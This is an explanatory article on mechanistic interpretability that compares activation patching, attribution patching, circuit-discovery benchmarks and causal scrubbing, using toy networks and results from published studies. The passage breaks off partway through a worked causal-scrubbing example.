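# Locating Features in Neural Networks: Activation Patching, Causal Scrubbing, Learned Subspaces, Concept Erasure and Sparse Dictionaries Compared

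## What it means to locate a feature

A neural network computes its output through a series of intermediate calculations that it learns in training, so no programmer decides where it will represent information such as the language of a sentence or whether a reviewer was unhappy. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find this information by studying the numbers inside the network. Much of the work consists of locating features, which means finding the part of the internal state that carries a given piece of information and determining whether the network uses it.

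Researchers use five main families of methods to locate features in a neural network. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of the network by swapping in values that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. Distributed alignment search uses training to find the part of the internal state whose replacement changes the output in a predicted way. Concept erasure deletes a concept and checks what the network then does worse. Sparse dictionaries split the internal state into a few entries from a large learned collection. These methods can give different answers about the same network, partly because "the feature is here" can mean several things.

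### Hidden vectors

A hidden vector, or activation, is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while it processes an input. Most current research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one hidden vector per token position, so a 32-layer model reading a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden vectors, each perhaps thousands of numbers long. A claim about where a feature is has to include both the layer and the token position.

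The layers of a transformer do not overwrite each other's work. Each one adds its result to the vector it received, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the running total. Apart from some rescaling, the hidden vector at layer ℓ and a given position is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_ℓ + M_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the token itself. A_k is the contribution of layer k's attention, which moves information between token positions, and M_k is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. This running total is called the residual stream. Information that layer 3 added may still be in the vector at layer 20, even if no layer in between has used it, so finding it at layer 20 is weak evidence of where the network computed it.

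### Neurons, directions, subspaces and dictionary entries

A feature is a part of a hidden vector proposed to carry one piece of information. The simplest candidate is a neuron, which is a single number in the vector. A direction is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and its value measures how much of the feature is present. A subspace consists of several independent directions, for information that one number cannot hold. A dictionary entry is a direction from a large learned collection, which usually has far more entries than the hidden vector has coordinates. The dictionary method rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few of these entries.

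The choice among neurons, groups of neurons and directions affects how hard the search is. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a researcher can test neurons one at a time, but that n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups and that there are infinitely many directions. Because a researcher can't test every direction, finding a good one takes an optimisation procedure, which introduces randomness and can fail in its own ways.

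A single neuron often stands for more than one thing, which makes it harder to work with. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which is hard to label. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads (the parallel units inside a layer's attention) and neurons in brains have the same problem.

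Part of the explanation is geometric. An MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so the individual coordinates matter to the calculation. The residual stream has no such special coordinates. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the network computes, so a concept has no particular reason to line up with a single coordinate. If one concept lies along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both coordinates respond to both concepts, although a 45-degree rotation would give each concept its own coordinate.

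The superposition hypothesis holds that networks encode more features than their hidden vectors have dimensions, by using directions that are only approximately at right angles. Elhage and colleagues studied this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with small networks that had to fit, for instance, five artificial features into two dimensions. Superposition arose when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs.

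Suppose five feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. If only one feature is active, it still has the highest reading. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The scheme works as long as such features are rarely active together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as accepting interference in exchange for capacity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the most likely candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

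Superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features in a network without superposition.

### The linear representation hypothesis

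Searching for directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of their hidden vectors. In the textbook example, from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so a single gender vector leads from "queen" to "king" and from "woman" to "man". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states a general version as h = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n, with one vector for each concept present.

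Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. A circle fits inside a two-dimensional subspace, so it only refutes the claim about single directions. But some recurrent networks store token position in onion-like shells, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue that isolating this feature would take a non-linear map rather than a rotation of the hidden vector.

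The weak version has the opposite problem, because no counterexample can refute it. A defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses rather than one. Lee and colleagues propose asking about only one model, one location, one feature and one dataset at a time, which gives narrower claims that can be shown to be false.

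Whether a feature appears to be represented linearly can depend on how it is defined. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used linear classifiers to read the state of the board from the model's hidden vectors. The classifiers were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying stones as black or white, but 99 per cent accurate at identifying whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but no weighted sum of those two facts yields it. Researchers who tested only for black and white would therefore have reported a non-linear representation.

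### Four things that "the feature is here" can mean

Suppose a researcher announces that sentiment sits in a certain direction at layer 15.

She may mean that the information is readable there. The standard tool for testing this is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from hidden vectors. To build one for sentiment, she collects the hidden vectors h for a few thousand positive and negative reviews, fits weights w and a threshold b so that w·h + b is above zero for the positive ones, and measures accuracy on held-out reviews. Researchers keep the classifier this simple because a more powerful probe can learn the task by itself, and its success is then weak evidence about the network. However, a linear probe can miss information present in another form, as in the Othello case.

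She may instead mean that the network uses the information at that place. Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two claims. A probe tests what information passes from the input to the hidden vector, while use concerns how the hidden vector affects the output, so even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing therefore produces many false positives, because parts of a network often correlate with a concept but play no role in what the network does with it.

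Evidence that a network uses a feature requires an intervention, in which researchers change an internal value while the network runs and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. In one well-known case, Anthropic researchers amplified a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. This shows that the model responds when researchers amplify the feature, but not whether ordinary inputs ever amplify it in the same way.

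Ablation is the kind of intervention that aims to remove information. The researcher replaces an activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, with noise, or with its value on some other input. She might set the neurons that seem to produce trees in an image generator to zero and check whether the trees disappear. Barez and colleagues turn the result into a necessity score:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated ÷ normal performance)

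A model whose accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent scores 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a component can matter in normal operation even if removing it barely changes the model's accuracy. Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers ablate one attention head, others sometimes compensate.

A stronger reading of the announcement is that changing this part alone is enough to change the behaviour. A network can use a part without this being true. For example, suppose a network averages two copies of a bit that is −1 or +1. If both copies are +1, flipping one lowers the output to 0, so the network uses that copy, but flipping it alone doesn't reverse the answer.

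Researchers often test sufficiency with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, while setting the proposed feature to the value it takes on a second input, the source. To predict the result, they write down a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that might describe what the network computes. Geiger and colleagues, whose wider aim is a formal theory of when such a description is faithful, use a task with two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has a variable P for "the first pair matches" and Q for "the second pair matches", and answers "true" when P and Q have the same value.

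Suppose the base input is a pentagon and a pentagon, then a triangle and a square, so P is true and Q is false. The source input is a square and a pentagon, then two triangles, so P is false and Q is true. The answer for each input is "false". But if the base's value of Q is replaced with the source's, P and Q are both true and the algorithm predicts "true". The swap is a demanding test because neither input produces that answer by itself. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which four neurons carry P and four others carry Q. They verified that every swap gave the output the algorithm predicts, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps with the predicted output, is 100 per cent.

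Finally, the researcher may mean that this is the only such part. No number of successful swaps on the same feature can show this. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a chat model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not rule out that other directions, other layers or some curved structure might also carry refusal.

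### A network with three numbers

A network small enough to check by hand makes these claims easier to distinguish. Its input is a single bit z, either −1 or +1. Its hidden vector has three coordinates, (c, a, d) = (z, z, 0), and its output is y = c + 2d. Since d is zero for both inputs, y = z.

| Coordinate | Value on input z | Weight in the output y |
|---|---|---|
| c | z | 1 |
| a | z | 0 |
| d | 0 | 2 |

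The coordinate c carries the answer to the output. The coordinate a holds an exact copy of the answer, but nothing later in the network uses it. The coordinate d is always zero, although the output depends on it twice as strongly as on c.

A probe that looks only at c recovers z every time, and so does a probe that looks only at a. A probe on d can do no better than a constant guess. Giving the probe all three coordinates does not help to choose between c and a. With weights w_c, w_a and w_d, its score is

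w_c·c + w_a·a + w_d·d = (w_c + w_a)·z

and the sign of this score is right on every input whenever w_c + w_a is positive. The weights (1, 0, 0) qualify, and so do (0, 1, 0). Even (−1, 2, 0) gives perfect accuracy, with a negative weight on the one coordinate that produces the output. A probe whose training favours small weights would split them evenly between c and a, and so place half its weight on a number that has no effect at all.

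More data would not help, because the network only ever produces two hidden vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and c equals a in both. The only difference between a and c is in the formula for y, which we can read directly here. In a language model, the corresponding formula involves billions of weights, so researchers instead change the activations and observe the output.

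## Activation patching: swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching is the most direct way to do this. A researcher performs the interchange intervention described above and measures how far the output moves towards the source's answer, but she doesn't need a high-level causal model to predict the result. She can try components one at a time to see which swaps affect the output, so patching suits the start of an investigation, before anyone has an explanation to test.

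*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis", although some authors reserve "causal tracing" for a version that uses random noise.

### The procedure

A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, became a standard test case after Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 which attention heads produce the answer in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 120 million parameters.

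1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and have different answers. Let the source be the sentence above. Let the base be the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that its answer is "John".
2. Run the model on the source and store ("cache") its activations.
3. Run the model on the base and record the output.
4. Run the model on the base again, but overwrite one component's activation, for instance the output of one attention head, with the stored value. All later layers compute their results from the altered value.
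5. Compare the outputs, then repeat step 4 for the next component.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

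effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) ÷ (LD_source − LD_base)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the source and −3 on the base, and that patching one head raises the base's value to −1.2. The effect is (−1.2 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.3, so patching this head alone closes 30 per cent of the gap between the two runs. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the source's preference for "Mary". A negative effect means the patch pushed the output further towards "John".

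In the three-number network, take z = −1 as the base and z = +1 as the source. The source's hidden vector is (1, 1, 0) and its output is +1.

| Coordinate patched | Hidden vector | Output y | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| c | (1, −1, 0) | +1 | 1 |
| a | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| d | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

Patching therefore distinguishes c from a, which no probe could do. But the zeros for a and d have different causes. Patching a changes its value, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Patching d replaces a zero with a zero, so the experiment doesn't test d, even though d has the largest weight in the output. In a language model, too, a null result can mean either that a component doesn't matter or that it had the same value on both inputs.

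### The choice of source input

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt instead shows where the model stores the language. This second comparison may miss the parts that recall the location, because the model uses them equally for both prompts.

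The same applies to the sentence about Mary and John. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to vary such a sentence, which carry over as follows:

| Names in the other input | Correct answer | What the patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | Mary | |
| Alice and John … John | Alice | the identity of the name |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | the identity and position of the indirect object |
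| John and Mary … Mary | John | its identity only, since it stays in first position |
| Mary and John … Alice | none | whether a name repeats at all |

The choice of which names to alter in the prompt can decide whether a search succeeds. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 small for the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, including three "name movers", which copy the right name into the output. When they altered only the second mention of the subject, they found at most one of the three, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they instead altered the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method found all three.

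Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between the two inputs for exploring, because a narrow contrast shows what each component responds to. To confirm a finished explanation, they recommend a wide range of inputs that varies everything the explanation mentions.

### Random noise or a different word

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which popularized the term "causal tracing", Meng and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the vectors that encode the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", rather than by writing a second prompt. They then restored the original activations to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". The strongest effects came from MLPs in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token, and they proposed that the model recalls facts there.

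Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger 2019 model, using 145 pairs of prompts in which one real subject could replace another. With noise, the effect of patching the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they swapped in another real subject instead, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together.

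However, noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Zhang and Nanda got a sharper peak by replacing tokens than by adding noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that real text never produces, and their evidence comes from the name movers in GPT-2 small. On ordinary sentences, these heads place 58 per cent of their attention on the indirect object. Under noise, they place 26 and 21 per cent on the two names. When Zhang and Nanda restored a group of earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers do, they recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). They call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

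The three-number network shows how noise could mislead. Suppose the input is z = +1 and noise turns the hidden vector (1, 1, 0) into (0.4, 0.7, −0.5). The output falls from 1 to 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Restoring c to 1 raises the output to 0, an effect of 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.38. Restoring d to 0 raises it to 0.4, an effect of 1 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.63. By this measure d matters more than c, although d is zero on every real input and so carries no information.

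Ablation runs the same risk, because zeros and averages can be as unnatural as noise. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a hypothetical pair of neurons whose joint values lie on a circle. Their average is the circle's centre, which no input produces. For this reason, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from another real input to zeros or averages.

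Meng and colleagues also patched several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda used the same noise and probability measure to compare the joint effect with the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15. Much of the sharpness of the original result therefore came from the experimental design. The middle layers may still matter for recalling facts, but the evidence that recall is concentrated there is weaker than the original plots suggest. GPT-2 XL answered only 49 per cent of the paired prompts correctly, which makes it a poor model for studying how facts are recalled.

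### Probability or logit difference

A researcher can measure the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so the same contribution can look large or small depending on what the rest of the model is doing. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

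In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall, this choice changed which tokens looked important. They divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and only 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so which position mattered more depended on the measure.

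Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads, called "negative name movers". In the corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant an effect below −0.027. They missed one of the negative heads because its effect was −0.022, but they detected both when they used logit difference instead.

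Logit difference can make a patch look helpful when it damages the model in general, because the damage lowers the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust logit difference more than the alternatives, but they advise checking the two logits separately. They warn against using accuracy as the metric in exploratory work, because many components each contribute a little and most never change the top answer on their own.

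### Patching in and patching out

The procedure above, called denoising, copies activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one to see what restores the behaviour. Noising copies activations in the other direction to see what breaks the behaviour. Plainer terms for the two are patching in and patching out.

Patching a component in and patching it out can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B. If C needs both, patching A out breaks the behaviour, but patching A in does not restore it because B still has the wrong value. If either one is enough, patching A in restores the behaviour, but patching A out has no effect because B still has the right value.

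| | Patch A in | Patch A out |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | no effect | breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | restores the behaviour | no effect |

Patching in tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching out tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both tests and combining the circuits they produce.

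Patching in can also miss parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and makes "Prize" a more likely output. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Patching in reveals only the neuron, because its stored activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A researcher who ran only this test could wrongly conclude that the neuron completes the phrase by itself. Patching out would reveal the whole circuit, since every part is necessary.

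### Following a path

Patching a component changes the input of everything after it. Suppose a researcher patches head A and the output changes. A may affect the output through a later head B, or it may act on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching separates them by letting the swap reach only one later component. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. Apart from rescaling, the altered input to B is

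B's new input = B's base input − A's base output + A's source output

All other components between A and B keep their base values. The researcher computes B's output from this new input, puts it into the base run and runs the rest of the model. If the model's output changes, the connection from A to B matters. Researchers call such a connection an edge, and they call a set of edges that performs a task a circuit.

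In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, patching in two edges is enough, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. To preserve the behaviour while patching out everything else, a researcher must also leave the edge from the head to the neuron untouched. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches of the residual stream, moving to heads and MLPs, and only then testing paths.

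*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* automates the search by working backwards from the output. The procedure tests each incoming edge, keeps those that matter and repeats the test on the components they come from. The obstacle is the number of edges, since according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), an exact test takes one run of the model per edge and even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges.

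### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. Let M be the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, a the base value of an activation and δ the difference between its source and base values. Exact patching computes M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching approximates this by

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · δ

The gradient measures how quickly M changes when the activation changes slightly. Two ordinary runs give δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, using the same calculation as in training. The amount of computation therefore hardly depends on how many components the researcher scores.

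In the three-number network, the gradient of y is (1, 0, 2). Going from z = −1 to z = +1 changes the hidden vector by (2, 2, 0). Multiplying these two vectors coordinate by coordinate gives an estimated effect of 2 for c and 0 for a and d. The estimates match exact patching because y is linear in the coordinates.

Now suppose the network cubes its result, so the output is y³. Its answers stay the same, and patching c still moves the output from −1 to +1, a true effect of 2. But the slope of y³ at y = −1 is 3, so attribution patching predicts 3 × 2 = 6. This is three times the true effect because attribution patching applies the slope at y = −1 to the whole change from −1 to +1.

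Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the base and source values. With five evenly spaced points (−0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8), the average slope is 0.96 and the estimate is 1.92. In a language model, a researcher can take these points between the two inputs or between the two activations at each layer. Using activations takes more computation because the researcher has to repeat the steps for every layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, an alternative that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal and needs only one backward pass.

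Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors are in practice. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that uses the curvature of M:

corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction can also proceed in several smaller steps.

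| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual recall | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction can make the estimate worse, as it did for Pythia-410M. In the cubed network, the second derivative of y³ at −1 is −6, so the correction adds ½ × (−6) × 2² = −12 and changes the estimate from 6 to −6, which has the wrong sign. Taking five smaller steps instead gives 1.68, closer to the true value of 2.

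The results on factual recall are weaker than the paper's headline figures, which include an 82 per cent cut in error for Llama on the indirect-object task. The five-step correction left an error of between 32 and 64 per cent on all five factual-recall pairs. Zhang and Wang created the corrupted factual prompts by inserting a random token, but that can't fully explain the weaker results, because they did the same for a number-comparison task, where the correction worked much better.

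Errors of this size can change which components a researcher notices. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head in layer 4 that ranked seventh by exact patching but twenty-seventh by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to twelfth. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to non-linear calculations later in the network, so a researcher can't predict it by looking at the patched component alone.

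They propose dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate and distrusting the estimate if the ratio is above 0.3. In the cubed network, this ratio is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. On Pythia-410M, the test flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that bad. The test takes little compute and is useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

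*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses exact patches on some components to learn the errors in the estimates for the others. It also notes that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that the resulting circuit behaves like the full model.

### How the methods compare on circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests exactly that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, had each method score the edges of a model and built circuits from the top-scoring ones, from 0.1 per cent of all edges up to the whole model. They then patched out everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the behaviour remained. With m as the logit difference, a circuit's faithfulness is

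faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) ÷ (m_model − m_empty)

where the empty circuit is the model with everything patched out. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

MIB summarises results across circuit sizes with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely can outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best and circuits that outperform the model also score worse. Researchers can use CPR to find the components that help performance and CMD to explain what the whole model does.

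These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
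| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average. Scoring whole components did much worse than scoring edges, partly because including a component means including all its outgoing edges. Replacing activations with values from another input generally gave better circuits than replacing them with averages, although MIB's evaluation favours the first method because it also uses values from another input.

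Exact edge patching measures the effects that the other methods only estimate. Surprisingly, it had one of the worst scores for Qwen, though it had the best for GPT-2 small on the same task. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately, while building a circuit involves removing thousands of edges together. If either of two edges is enough to deliver the name, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Keeping only the highest-scoring edges then drops both, and the circuit fails.

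Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to perform the indirect-object task through edges they had chosen, then measured how well each method ranked those edges above the others. Exact patching scored 0.28, while random ranking should score about 0.5 and scored 0.44 in their test. Having too few examples seems an incomplete explanation, because too little data would normally push a score towards chance rather than well below it. Interactions between edges may not fully explain the result either, since a method that learns which edges to keep by considering many at once wasn't the best performer.

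*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams tried to beat these results with eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of three kinds of attribution patching with a method that learns which edges to prune. They reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients.

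Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on resampled data and discarded edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. Their method got some of the best CMD scores, but also a poor 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where plain attribution patching got 0.09. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their method got a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for Qwen on the same task.

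Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. They didn't compare running times, and many submissions covered only a few of the models. The results also suggest that findings on GPT-2 small don't reliably hold for larger models. Exact patching and path scoring both worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 small but failed on Qwen, which has only about four times as many parameters.

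Two papers from 2026 extend these comparisons to smaller parts of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces gradients with relevance patching in two of MIB's strongest methods and reports that this works well for both edges between large components and individual neurons. *Matryoshka attribution* trains a model to produce the importance scores and adds neurons and dictionary entries to the benchmark. The rankings from this method and several existing ones disagreed mostly about the MLPs. Earlier studies of the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small had little chance of revealing this disagreement because that circuit consists of attention heads.

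### Backup components and redundant causes

Networks sometimes compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 small, when a researcher ablates a name mover head, a backup head that had contributed little begins to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and its backup replaces 1.4 of that, ablating the head lowers the difference by only 0.6. The ablation still detects the head but measures less than a third of its contribution.

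Mueller points out that ablating one component at a time will find the main head but miss the backup, which does nothing until the main head is gone. Ablating the components already found and searching again can reveal the backup.

The problem is worse when two components do the same job at the same time and either would be enough. Ablating just one changes almost nothing, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters, and she doesn't know which component to ablate first to expose the other. Testing every combination would solve the problem, but there are far too many. Mueller recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, which can reveal a component that is sufficient but not necessary.

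Mueller also acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had shown that large language models contain components that are redundant in this strict sense, although backup heads were well documented. When several components support the same answer, each usually adds something to the score, which patching can detect. It remains unclear how much researchers miss because of strict redundancy.

Patching can also miss components because they are too far from the output. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The published circuit contained a dictionary entry in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but showed nothing feeding into it. When he measured effects on that entry instead of on the model's answer, he found earlier entries that detect particular numbers, then number sequences, then increasing sequences. An indirect cause may have no measurable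 effect on the final answer, so a search based only on the answer can miss earlier steps in the computation.

### Whether localisation tells researchers where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layers picked out by causal tracing are not the best ones to edit when changing a fact. Meng and colleagues had hoped that causal tracing would show where to change a fact as well as where the model recalls it. On that view, if the MLPs in certain layers retrieve the location of the Eiffel Tower, those layers should be the ones to edit to make the model output "Rome".

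One possible reply is that the localisation was incomplete. Mueller asks whether the causes missed by single-component tests could explain part of the mismatch. Zhang and Nanda's results give another reason to doubt the localisation, because the peak in the middle layers depends heavily on using noise and on patching several layers at once.

But the mismatch could also arise if the localisation were perfect. Suppose someone wants the three-number network to output +1 when z = −1. Patching correctly identifies c as the coordinate that carries z. Raising c by 2 gives the desired output, but so does raising d by only 1, because d has twice the weight. So d is the easiest coordinate to edit, even though it carries no information about the input. Hase and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute a claim about where a model carries a fact, and a successful edit doesn't confirm one.

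## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation by resampling

Patching measures what individual components do, which isn't enough to explain the network. Causal scrubbing tests a complete explanation all at once. The researcher writes down how she thinks the network produces a behaviour, then replaces every activation that her explanation implies can be replaced without hurting performance. If performance drops, her explanation is wrong or incomplete. The method doesn't search for features, so she has to come up with the explanation some other way.

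Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Its researchers wanted an automatic check to replace the improvised tests that most interpretability papers used.

### The procedure

An explanation consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of named variables, and a matching between the two. Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the checks. A fourth component, C, also feeds into D, but she thinks it is irrelevant. The test then runs as follows:

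1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its correct answer is the one used for scoring.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component that matters under the explanation, draw a new input on which the component's variable has the same value.
3. For the components that don't matter, draw any input at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into each relevant component, until you reach the input layer.
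5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and score it. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the scores.

In one example, the reference input is (5, 6, 7) and the answer is "true". D's variable is true for this input, so the algorithm draws another input for which it is true, such as (8, 0, 4). This input passes the first check and fails the second. For A, the algorithm therefore draws another input that passes the first check, such as (9, 1, 2), and for B another that fails the second, such as (6, 2, 9). C can take its value from any input. D now combines activations from three different inputs, none of which is the reference, and should still output "true".

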